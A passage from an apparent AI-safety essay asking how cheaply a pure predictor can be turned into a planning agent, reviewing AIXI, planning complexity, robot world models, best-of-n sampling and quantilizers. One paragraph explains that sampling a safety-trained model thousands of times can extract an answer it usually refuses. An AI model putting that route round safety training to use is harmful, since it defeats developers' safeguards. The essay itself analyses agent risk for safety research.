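Commenters on Armstrong's post proposed simpler protections. One suggested telling the tool to make a million paperclips and stop, since an agent that kept making them would break the instruction. The same commenter noted that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool could suggest a plan and stop, but the plan could still turn the tool into an agent. He accepted that his argument was clearest in toy cases and that it was an open question how far it applied to real systems.

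The argument is weaker against a bare predictor that is given a list of actions. If the charity asks only about laboratories and drug screening, it gets two probabilities and no suggestion to build an agent. Someone has to add that option to the list, but many people would. In the same April interview, Bengio said the world "is demanding and building" agents with goals. A company that asked for the best way to handle its invoices and got the answer "build an agent" would probably see no reason to refuse.

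## The computational cost of planning when the world model is given

The health line asked its predictor nine questions and chose among three actions, which takes a computer almost no time. Most plans have more steps. A company entering a new market has to decide what to do each month, for years, based on how customers respond to its earlier decisions. If comparing all the possible futures takes more computing power than anyone has, premise 2 fails because adding a planner takes too much computation.

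To see how much computation planning takes by itself, suppose somebody already has a perfect world model and can query it as often as they like.

### A second phone call

In the health line's table, going to hospital scored 92 and taking antibiotics at home scored 88.4. Now suppose the staff can ask callers who take antibiotics to ring back after two days. The predictor gives an 80 percent chance that the caller will be better by then, in which case staying at home is worth 98. If the caller is worse, staying at home is worth 50 and going to hospital is worth 75.

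A caller who stays at home whatever happens gets 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 50 = 88.4, as before. But the staff can wait for the second call before deciding. Giving antibiotics now, then sending the caller to hospital if they get worse, is worth 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 75 = 93.4. This beats going to hospital at once, so looking one step further ahead has changed the best first action.

The calculation alternates between taking the highest value wherever the staff choose and taking the probability-weighted average wherever the outcome depends on chance. Computer scientists call this method *expectimax*. It finds the best plan for any number of steps, as long as the predictions are right and there is enough time to finish the calculation.

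### A trillion branches

AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines expectimax with the most general predictor anyone has defined. Hutter (2012) identifies its two key elements as universal learning and planning under uncertainty in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

The learning element is *Solomonoff induction*, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It predicts by taking a weighted average over every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so simple explanations count for most. In theory, this works very well. If a forecaster who knew the true rules of the world would make *E* errors, Solomonoff induction would make at most *E* plus a term that grows like √*E*, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015).

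If ξ stands for this predictor, AIXI's next action is

a* = argmaxₐ₁ Σₓ₁ maxₐ₂ Σₓ₂ … maxₐₘ Σₓₘ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) · ξ(x₁ … xₘ | a₁ … aₘ)

Here *m* is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, each *a* is an action, each *x* is what the agent observes next, and each *r* is the reward that comes with the observation. Everything to the left of ξ is the planner. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter first writes the planner for a world whose probabilities are known, then replaces those probabilities with ξ and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. In theory, then, adding this one-line planner to a general predictor produces a general agent.

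Running that line is much harder than writing it. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by 100, so looking six steps ahead means checking 100⁶ = 10¹² branches. A computer that checked a billion branches a second would take about 17 minutes to look six steps ahead, 28 hours to look seven, and about 3,200 years to look ten.

The predictor has a different problem, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Leike and Hutter showed that when the rules of the world are known and computable, an ordinary computer can find an action as close to the best as anyone wants. When the agent has to use Solomonoff's predictor, a program can only keep revising its answer until it settles near the right one, with no way to tell when it has. The same is true of Solomonoff's predictions by themselves. So if a nearly best action is good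 enough, adding the planner makes AIXI no less computable than its predictor, and the only obstacle to planning itself is computing time. Leike and Hutter point out that with unlimited computing power, exhaustive search would make chess and Go trivial, but driving a car or babysitting a nephew would still be hard.

### Sampling the future

Much of the trillion comes from counting every possible observation, but a planner can estimate an average from a sample instead. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) presents an algorithm that does this. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action.) For each action, the algorithm draws some sample outcomes from a simulator, then does the same from each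 of those outcomes, and continues to a fixed depth. Kearns and colleagues proved that the resulting random tree can be used to find a near-optimal action, even though it covers only a vanishing fraction of the full tree. The algorithm's running time doesn't depend on the number of states.

Suppose the agent has 10 actions and a camera that could return any of a million images. The full tree for six steps has (10 × 1,000,000)⁶ = 10⁴² branches. If five sample images per action were enough, the sampled tree would have 50⁶, or about 16 billion, no matter how many images the camera could return. (The mathematical guarantee needs many more than five samples.) But each extra step still multiplies the work by 50, so looking ten steps ahead would take about three years on a computer that checks a billion branches per second.

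A planner can also save work by valuing each state only once per step. It starts from the last step, calculates the value of every state there, and uses those values for the step before. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that when the agent can see which state it is in, the time needed grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Planning is therefore easy for a robot on a warehouse floor with 10,000 squares. But a control room with 100 on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and no computer can store a value for each.

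Planning is harder when the agent can't see the true state, because it has to plan for every sequence of observations it might receive. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version of the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody has found a fast general method for such problems.

Planning can be this hard even with no chance and no hidden information. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed a simple planning language in which each action has a list of facts that must hold beforehand and a list of facts that it makes true or false, so the result of any single action is easy to work out. Bylander showed that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has only two preconditions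 and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, start from this result and study the case with one precondition and one effect, whose exact difficulty is still an open question.

Perfect prediction therefore doesn't make planning easy in general, but these theorems are about the worst cases. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) points out that approximate methods often do well with far less computation than the worst case would need. People also run airlines and build bridges without solving PSPACE-complete problems exactly. An agent built from scratch would face the same limits as a converted predictor, so the theorems are no reason to think the converted predictor is less dangerous.

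### Why Go took so long

The board game Go is a good test because its rules are a perfect world model. A program that knows them can compute the exact board position after any move. Programmers had these rules when they began writing Go programs in the 1960s, but no program beat one of the world's best players in a match until DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016.

Exhaustive search is infeasible in Go. The first stone can go on any of 361 points and the next on any of the remaining 360, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways to play the first six moves. Checking them at a billion a second would take 25 days, and a game often lasts more than 200 moves.

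A planner that can't search to the end of the game has to stop somewhere and judge who is ahead. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough answer, though Hutter remarks that an agent that counted pieces and looked only one move ahead would play very badly. In Go, counting the stones is a poor way to predict who will win. Go programs improved when they began playing many quick games from a position to the end and counting the wins, and improved again when those quick games used some knowledge of Go instead of random moves. AlphaGo added neural networks trained to suggest good moves and to estimate who would win. Genewein and colleagues conclude that, across AI, giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, and that the advances come from searching more efficiently, for instance with learned value estimates.

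Programmers had a perfect world model of Go for decades and still couldn't build a good planner, but this is weak evidence that predictor-only systems are safe, because the rules of Go are a very limited predictor. They specify what the board will look like after a move, but not how likely Black is to win from there. A general predictor should be able to predict both, since who will win a game is an ordinary forecasting question, and Google's chess network learned to forecast this for chess.

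The forecast depends on who is playing. A predictor trained on amateur games might give Black a 60 percent chance of winning because amateurs usually miss White's best reply. A planner needs the chance of winning if its own later moves are good, but it hasn't chosen those moves yet. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, addressed this by searching with its current network, training the network to predict the moves the search picked, and repeating the process with the improved network.

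### An AIXI that runs on a workstation

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a working agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that replaces both halves of AIXI with approximations a computer can run.

Its predictor uses context tree weighting (CTW), which predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. It averages over a huge number of simple models, each a small tree of rules such as "after 01, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.3". A mathematical shortcut gives the exact average without checking the models one by one.

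The planner is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It imagines one future at a time and uses the results to decide which future to imagine next. At a point *h* that it has already visited, it picks the action *a* with the highest

V(*ha*) + C · √( log T(*h*) / T(*ha*) )

V(*ha*) is the average reward so far from taking *a* there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. T counts visits, and C is a constant. The second term is large for actions the planner has rarely tried, so the planner keeps checking them but spends most of its time on actions that look good. The predictor supplies what happens after each action. When the planner reaches a point it hasn't visited before, it takes random actions up to the horizon, adds up the rewards, and updates the averages along the path. Veness and colleagues' outline of the whole planner is 36 lines long.

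The agent played several small games without being told the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points, and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's true position 85 percent of the time. To play nearly perfectly, the agent needed 25,000 simulated futures per decision, which took 10.6 seconds on a workstation of the time. In a maze with a piece of cheese, it needed 500 futures and half a second per decision. In a three-card version of poker, it needed a tenth of a second per decision, but it first had to learn from five million rounds of experience.

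Most of the games needed little planning, so these times are weak evidence that planning takes little computation. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a planner that compared only first actions and chose all later ones at random, the scores barely changed in seven of the eight games. The exception was a harder tiger game in which the player starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before opening a door. In that game, the tree search gained an average of 3.97 points per step, while the simpler planner lost an average of 0.97.

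In a further experiment, they trained context tree weighting to predict which actions the agent's own search would choose, and replaced the random actions with these predictions. The agent did significantly better.

### An agent that predicts itself

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took that idea as far as it would go. Their idealised agent, Self-AIXI, has AIXI's predictor of the world and a similar predictor of its own actions, which it learns from its record of what it has done. To choose an action, it asks how much reward it can expect if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will:

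a* = argmaxₐ Q(*h*, *a*)

Here *h* is the history so far and Q is that expected reward. AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, but this one does so only at the present step. Self-AIXI then adds the action it picks to this history, which changes its prediction of what it will do next time.

Suppose the health line's records show that when callers on antibiotics got worse, the staff sent half of them to hospital. Getting worse is then worth 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = 62.5, and starting with antibiotics is worth 90.9, so the rule sends a new caller straight to hospital for 92. But some people start antibiotics on their own doctor's advice and call when they get worse. For them the rule compares 75 with 50 and always chooses hospital. As these decisions enter the records, the predicted share sent to hospital rises. Once it passes 72 percent, starting with antibiotics is worth more than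 92 and the rule recommends it to new callers, so the health line has reached the best two-step plan by improving one step at a time.

An agent needs much less computation per decision if it evaluates only one way of behaving in the future, which it can do by sampling. With 10 actions and six steps, sampling 10,000 imagined futures per action takes 600,000 predictions, compared with a trillion branches in a full search, and estimates each action's chance of success to within about one percentage point. Looking twice as far ahead doubles the work instead of squaring it. However, the agent needs experience from many decisions to improve.

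Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's as time goes to infinity, under three conditions:

- The true world must be among the possibilities that the agent considers.
- The agent's own policy must be among the policies it considers when it predicts itself. The set of all computable policies won't do, because Self-AIXI is itself incomputable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) deals with this by using a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which can consult the same device.
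- The agent mustn't be much worse at handling situations it avoids than situations it reaches. The health line would break this condition if it sent every new caller to hospital and nobody else ever rang. It would never see its own better decisions, so it would go on underrating antibiotics. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases, but they haven't proved it.

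The theorem gives no limit on how long the improvement takes. Catt and colleagues added self-prediction to MC-AIXI-CTW and compared it with the original on five of the small games, using 500 imagined futures per decision. After 10,000 steps in the cheese maze, the self-predicting version averaged a gain of 1.08 points per step, while the original averaged a loss of 1.0. It also scored clearly higher in the tiger game and a four-by-four grid, and about the same as the original in the other two games. Each result comes from a single run, and both versions still used tree search. The experiment is therefore evidence that self-prediction makes a planner more efficient, but it does not test whether an agent can do without one.

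### The price of a good estimate

Most of the computation in planning goes into getting good estimates of how promising a situation is. The search procedure takes only a few dozen lines of code, which anyone can copy. It hardly has to look ahead if the estimates are very good, but without good estimates it has to look all the way to the end, which takes vastly more computation.

How much computation a planner adds depends on what the predictor can already forecast. Genewein and colleagues report that, in principle, most of AIXI's computational work can move into the predictor. If a pharmaceutical company asks how likely a half-finished research programme is to produce an approved drug, a predictor that has learned from thousands of such programmes may give a good answer, and a short program can use those answers to choose the next experiment. For a goal that nobody has pursued before, the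 predictor may have little relevant experience to draw on. Whoever adds the planner must then run a deep search, or many rounds of practice like AlphaZero's. Go programs could practise quickly because a computer can play out a whole game in an instant. A company entering a new market can't practise that way unless its world model stays accurate over years of simulated business.

A developer could increase the computation needed to turn the model into a planner by releasing a predictor that forecasts only the next step. But this would remove the long-range forecasts, which provide much of a general predictor's value to users and are also what a planner needs most.

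## Experiments that add planners to learned world models

A world model trained on recordings makes mistakes, unlike the rules of Go, and it may never have learned what actions do. Several research teams have still used trained predictors of video or behaviour to control a robot arm or a game character. Their papers report how much extra data, training and computing time this took, so the experiments directly test the premise that adding a planner takes few resources.

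### Sixty-two hours of robot recordings

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) started with a predictor trained without data about actions. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The training program hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict a compressed description of the missing parts (a long list of numbers) instead of the pixels, so it did not have to predict details like the position of every leaf on a tree.

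This network could fill gaps in a video but could not answer an action query. The researchers therefore froze it and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on top of it. They used just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The recordings show the arm and list its hand's position and angle, along with how far its gripper is open. From these, the second network learned to predict how the scene would look after a given movement. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for task or success, so the training did not reward the network for completing tasks.

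The planner is a short loop around this world model:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the finished task, such as the gripper holding a cup, and the first network turns it into a compressed description.
2. The program draws 800 random movements of the arm.
3. The world model predicts the description of the scene after each movement, and the program measures how far each prediction is from the goal.
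4. The program keeps the 10 closest movements and draws 800 new ones from around their average. It refines the movements ten times in this way.
5. The arm makes the resulting movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The loop needs no training. It makes about 8,000 predictions per movement, which took 16 seconds on one consumer graphics processor (GPU). Assran and colleagues also put the same kind of planner around Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. Even with a tenth as many samples, this version took four minutes per movement, and it never picked up an object and put it somewhere else.

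Meta's team tested its system in two laboratories that do not appear in the recordings, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, the team ran Octo, a policy that other researchers had trained to imitate more than a million robot recordings. Meta's team trained Octo further on Droid before the comparison.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
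| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner looked only one movement ahead, so it could not work out that it had to grasp the cup before carrying it. For the pick-and-place tasks, people did the long-range planning by supplying two extra photographs as goals, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The program switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of movements. People also had to try several camera positions by hand, because the model misjudged the direction of movements from some of them.

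### Bigger predictors, much the same planner

Meta's follow-up, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), removed the extra photographs. It trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings with actions from 12 kinds of robot. Given one photograph of the final scene, the largest model grasped an object in 67 percent of trials, lifted one in 50 percent, and picked one up and placed it in 27 percent. Planning took several seconds on multiple GPUs. A policy called π0.5, which follows written instructions, did better at pick-and-place (53 percent) but never lifted an object when told to.

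Most of the improvement came from the predictor. Zholus and colleagues varied the size and training of the world model while keeping the planner's settings fixed for each robot, except for how far it looked ahead on harder tasks. In simulation, the arm began to get around obstacles when the model had been trained with about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. No model trained with much less than 10²² operations could push an object to a target. The team released all the models together with the planning code, so anyone who downloads the predictor also gets a planner.

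Other groups have reported large gains this year. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which describes a scene as a set of objects, reached 86.1 percent success across four kinds of simulated robot task, compared with 35.2 percent for V-JEPA 2.1, an update of Meta's model. On placing objects, the success rates were 76.7 percent and zero. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a model trained on images and text proposes the robot's movements and a world model predicts their results, so two general-purpose predictors do the planning together.

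A video predictor can also produce a plan without being given a list of actions. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes systems that generate a video of the task being done, then use a second network to infer which movements would produce those frames.

Planning by asking a predictor for a sequence that ends well goes back to two papers from 2021. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which learns to predict records of behaviour as one long sequence of situations, actions and rewards. The researchers turned a standard search for likely continuations into a planner by making it favour continuations with high total reward. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues dropped the search and instead prompted the model with a high reward, as in Raymond D's example of the bad gamble. Both systems did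 about as well as the best methods designed for the same tasks.

### A hundred hours to predict, 2,541 to act

The robot tasks take a few minutes at most, whereas finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play, without it ever interacting with the real game.

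To find out how many recorded actions the world model needed, the researchers trained several versions on all the video but supplied the mouse and keyboard records for only part of it. They scored each version on a scale from 0 percent (the accuracy of a model trained with no action records) to 100 percent (the accuracy of one trained with all of them). With 100 hours of records, the model scored 85 percent on one measure of accuracy and 100 percent on another. With 10 hours, it scored 53 and 75 percent. Another version had action records only from the game's ordinary landscape, yet it scored 76 and 80 percent on the same two measures when predicting the effects of actions in two strange-looking regions for which it had only video.

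These results weaken the objection that a predictor can't learn cause and effect just by observing. The model did need data on people acting, but it learned most of what it needed to answer action queries from a small sample of other people's actions.

To play well, the agent that looked for diamonds learned from the action records for the whole dataset and trained for two more phases after the world model was ready. First the network learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict whether each task would succeed. Then it practised by reinforcement learning in games simulated by the world model. Practice hardly changed the success rate for making a stone pickaxe, which went from 89.4 to 90.1 percent. It helped more on the harder steps, raising the rate for an iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 percent and for a diamond from zero to 0.7 percent of 1,000 games. As with the robot arm,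 people supplied the long-range plan, in this case a list of subtasks from chopping wood to mining the diamond.

### The best-looking action

A planner that searches a learned world model for the action with the best predicted outcome will find actions whose outcomes the model overestimates as well as good actions, which is the obstacle Bengio warned about.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 actions that are all truly worth 0. The predictor's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. About one error in a thousand exceeds 3.1, so one of the actions will probably look about that good. On average, the best-looking action appears to be worth about 3.2, though choosing it gains nothing. If the planner compares a million such actions, that average rises to about 4.9.

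Suppose one more action is added, and it is truly worth 2. Its predicted value will usually be lower than that of the most overrated worthless action, so the planner will choose it only about 12 percent of the time. Halving the predictor's errors would raise that to about 76 percent. A modest improvement in the predictor can therefore make a planner much better.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured the effect on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner they started with adjusted its candidate actions up to 90 times, each time reducing the predicted distance to the goal. They then ran the actions in the simulator to see where the robot ended up. The first 10 adjustments cut the true distance from 25.3 to 23.0, in the model's own units. After 90 adjustments it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between prediction and result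 had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

By then the world model's scores were no better than chance at identifying the best of the planner's results. The best of eight results received the top score 12 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when the same model scored eight action sequences from the training recordings.

The measure of success can be wrong too. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) examines planners that, like Meta's, choose the action that brings the compressed description closest to the goal. The description of a tipped cup can be close to that of an upright one. When the goal was forty steps away, planning failed in 38 to 52 percent of trials in a cup task and 41 to 76 percent in another task, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Most failures were irreversible.

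### Keeping the planner honest

One remedy is to keep the planner close to actions the predictor has seen. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in the recordings. Hafner and colleagues penalised Dreamer 4's policy for moving away from its imitation of human players. They also trained the world model on ordinary stretches of play, excluding those selected because a task succeeded, so that it wouldn't predict success too often. According to *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), the Decision Transformer's training provides similar protection by tying its actions to the recorded behaviour. But a planner held close to the recordings will probably miss a good action that nobody in them tried.

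Liu and colleagues reduced the amount of search by training an extra network on the same recordings to propose plans for reaching a given goal. They used the world model mainly to choose among the proposals, after five small adjustments to each. Success in the maze rose from 67.6 to 89.1 percent, and planning took one twenty-sixth as much computation. Carrying out a single proposal without checking it succeeded only 44.7 percent of the time. The method doesn't always produce a good controller. In one version of a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, success rose only from 9.3 to 22.7 percent.

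A developer can also improve the predictor where the planner depends on it most. When a world model looks several steps ahead, it uses its own predictions as input, so small errors grow. Zholus and colleagues trained their models on chains of ten predictions instead of two. Each training step took more compute, and the change helped only models trained with more than about 10²¹ operations, but in those models planning around obstacles improved steadily with scale.

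Replanning after every movement keeps errors from building up, but it requires a new search each time. It also can't help after some mistakes, such as knocking over a cup.

None of these difficulties makes a converted predictor harmless. A planner that exploits the predictor's errors will fail at some tasks, but it may also do damage by taking an action the predictor wrongly rated as safe.

### How the costs compare

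For V-JEPA 2, the conversion took little data and computation compared with the original training. Assran and colleagues used more than 16,000 hours of internet video for every hour of robot recordings. The video network trained on about 774 million clips and the action network on about 24 million, or 3 percent as many. A robot clip probably takes more computation than a video clip, but training the action network still seems to have used less than a tenth of the computation used to train the video network.

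The planner needed no training. A pick-and-place attempt takes 18 movements and about five minutes on one GPU. Pretraining the largest version of the video network took roughly seven years of GPU time, enough for more than 700,000 such attempts if the GPUs were equally fast.

The other systems divide their costs differently:

- **RoboJEPA** needed far more recordings with actions, but they went into building the predictor. Its planner, like the one for V-JEPA 2, needed no training.
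- **The Trajectory Transformer** also became a controller through search alone, while **the Decision Transformer** needed only a request for high reward.
- **CriticJEPA** required an additional network, trained on recordings that the developers of the world model already had.
- **Dreamer 4** needed action records for about 4 percent of its video to predict well. To act well, it used the records for all of it and two more phases of training, which makes it the weakest support for the claim that conversion is cheap.

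These ratios are good evidence about short tasks with a clear goal, but weaker evidence about using a general predictor to run a company. A photograph can show a cup on a shelf but not a successful product launch, so the user would need another way to score predictions. The robot could also try again after a failed grasp, whereas a company might discover an error in a two-year plan only after spending the money.

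A general predictor would have some advantages over these systems. It could estimate the chance of achieving a goal described in words and suggest the intermediate steps that people supplied to the robot arm and to Dreamer 4. Its training text would also describe what people did and what happened next, so its developers might not need a separate training stage to teach it about actions. The experiments with video and robots did not test these advantages.

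## Sampling many outputs and keeping the best

Meta's researchers had their own copy of the world model they planned with. Many language model users can only send the model text and read its replies, but that is enough to build a planner. In *best-of-n sampling*, the user asks for *n* outputs, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no training and no access to the model's weights.

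Suppose a small company wants a delivery schedule that suits its vans, drivers and customers. It asks a language model for a schedule 100 times, and a short program checks each schedule for clashes and adds up the fuel cost. If a fraction *p* of the model's schedules are good enough, the chance that at least one of *n* independent schedules is good enough is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one schedule in 100 is good enough (*p* = 0.01), 100 draws have a 63 percent chance of including at least one good enough schedule, and 500 draws have a 99.3 percent chance. If the model never writes a good enough schedule (*p* = 0), more draws don't help.

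The formula also applies when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous questions. If the model still answers one request in 1,000, someone who asks 5,000 times and can recognise the answer has a 99.3 percent chance of getting it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that other researchers have used best-of-n to get past safety training.

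### How far the choice strays from the model

Best-of-n can only return an output that the model wrote in one of its *n* draws, so it makes any particular output at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single draw.

The usual measure of the overall change is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output that best-of-n might return, divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the model alone, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs best-of-n returns. It is zero if the selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The standard bound is

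KL divergence ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This gives 1.84 nats for *n* = 16 and 5.91 nats for *n* = 1,000, or typical factors of about 6 and 370.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the scorer prefers "yes", the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many answers the user draws. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because a model rarely writes the same long text twice.

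Most of the improvement comes from the first few draws. A user can test the best of *n* outputs by comparing it with one more output from the same model. Each of the *n* + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the best, so the selected output wins at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 94 percent for 16 draws and 99.9 percent for 1,000. To find an output that the model writes once in a billion tries, the user needs about a billion draws.

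### A hundred good moves in a row

When a plan has many steps, successful versions can be too rare to find by sampling. In Bengio's Go example, one move in 100 is good and a player must find about 100 good moves to win, so random play wins with probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Sampling a trillion whole games and keeping the best would still give only about a 10⁻¹⁸⁸ chance of finding a winning one.

Now suppose the user has a scorer that recognises a good move when it sees one. The program draws 1,000 random moves, plays one that the scorer approves, waits for the opponent's reply and repeats. The chance that none of the 1,000 moves is good is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the program finds a good move all 100 times in 99.6 percent of games. It needs 100,000 draws per game. If it stops drawing as soon as the scorer approves a move, it needs only about 10,000 on average. (In Go, a program could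 simply score every legal move, as Google's chess program did, but nobody can list every possible next paragraph of a business plan.)

The moves are as random as before. The program wins because the scorer checks after each move whether the game is still on track to be won, so the planning happens in the scorer. If the scorer could only recognise a finished, winning game, the user would have to sample whole games again.

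The scorer also has to be very accurate, because searching for high scores also turns up its mistakes. Suppose it approves every good move and one in 1,000 of the bad ones. Since bad moves are 99 times as common, about 9 percent of the approved moves are bad, and the chance of 100 good moves in a row is below one in 10,000. For that chance to be 99 percent, the scorer could approve only about one in a million bad moves. Real games require less accuracy, because one weak move doesn't always lose and opponents make mistakes.

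Botta, Li and Mehta (2025) study the same effect in text in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. Their scorer checks whether an unfinished text could still be continued in a way that meets the user's requirements. They prove that, even in very simple settings, such a scorer can make an intractable writing task tractable. In their experiments, letting the program erase the last few tokens and try again also helped.

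The scorer might be a set of tests for software, but for most other goals the obvious scorer is a general predictor. The delivery company could show it half a schedule and ask how likely the finished version is to keep every customer supplied. Bengio and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that reliably reaching a rare outcome takes "a signal of proximity". LawZero's design withholds such a signal during training, which is part of LawZero's argument that dangerous predictors are unlikely. After training, however, users can get such a signal for their own goals by asking the predictor how well a plan is going.

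### Drawing out what a model can already do

Developers usually improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same improvement from sampling alone, using the model's own probabilities as the scorer.

Their method is designed to draw each complete text with a probability proportional to *p*⁴, where *p* is the probability the model gives that text. This makes likely texts much more likely relative to unlikely ones.

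Suppose a solution can begin in one of two ways. Opening A leads to one solution, which has a probability of 40 percent, and opening B leads to two, with 30 percent each. A common way to make a model's output less random is to sharpen each word choice separately, by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. With a fourth power, this gives opening B a probability of 84 percent, because B starts at 60 percent. Sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions in the same way gives opening A 61 percent, because the most likely solution starts with A. Sharpening whole solutions therefore takes into account what can follow each opening, which Karan and Du describe as an implicit bias towards planning.

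Calculating these probabilities exactly would mean considering every possible text, so the program approximates them by rewriting. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and has the model write a new version from there. The program usually keeps the new version if it's more probable, and keeps it only some of the time if it's less probable. After ten attempts, it goes on to the next block. In all, the model writes about nine times as many tokens as it would in one ordinary answer.

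Karan and Du compared the results with a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Sharpening each word separately | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpening whole texts | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
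| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and science. It beat reinforcement learning in programming, but this is less impressive because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. About three quarters of the gain in mathematics came from sharpening each word separately, a much simpler method that takes no extra computation.

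The experiment is still good evidence that a predictor can have skills that don't show in its ordinary answers. Karan and Du also cite earlier studies in which a model without reinforcement learning overtook the trained version once each had many attempts at a problem. In those cases, the predictor could already produce the correct solutions, and training mostly made them more likely on the first try.

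Karan and Du's method has two limits as a way of adding a planner. It needs the model's probabilities, which anyone running their own copy of the model can calculate but a company selling access may not provide. It also scores outputs by those probabilities whatever the user's goal. This is useful in mathematics, where a more probable argument is more often correct. But the probabilities don't depend on whether the delivery company wants to save fuel or please its customers, so if it wants schedules chosen for its own goal, it still has to supply a score for that goal.

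Several groups have built on the method this year. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the sampling. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up that shares the original paper's main title, focuses on cutting the text at decision points. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) combines sampling with further training on examples.

### Choosing from the top tenth

If choosing the highest score is risky, a planner can select less strictly. Jessica Taylor proposed this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her *quantilizer* starts with a collection of possible actions, weighted for example by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10 percent, or the top 1 percent.

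This is easy to approximate by sampling from a predictor of human behaviour. The program samples 1,000 plans a person might write, scores them, and picks one at random from the best 100.

Picking at random from the top 10 percent makes any action at most ten times as likely as it would be if the system copied the person, so, as Taylor shows, the expected harm is also at most ten times as high. Suppose one human plan in a million would cause a disaster, but the scorer wrongly ranks that plan first. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of all plans will always choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it each time.

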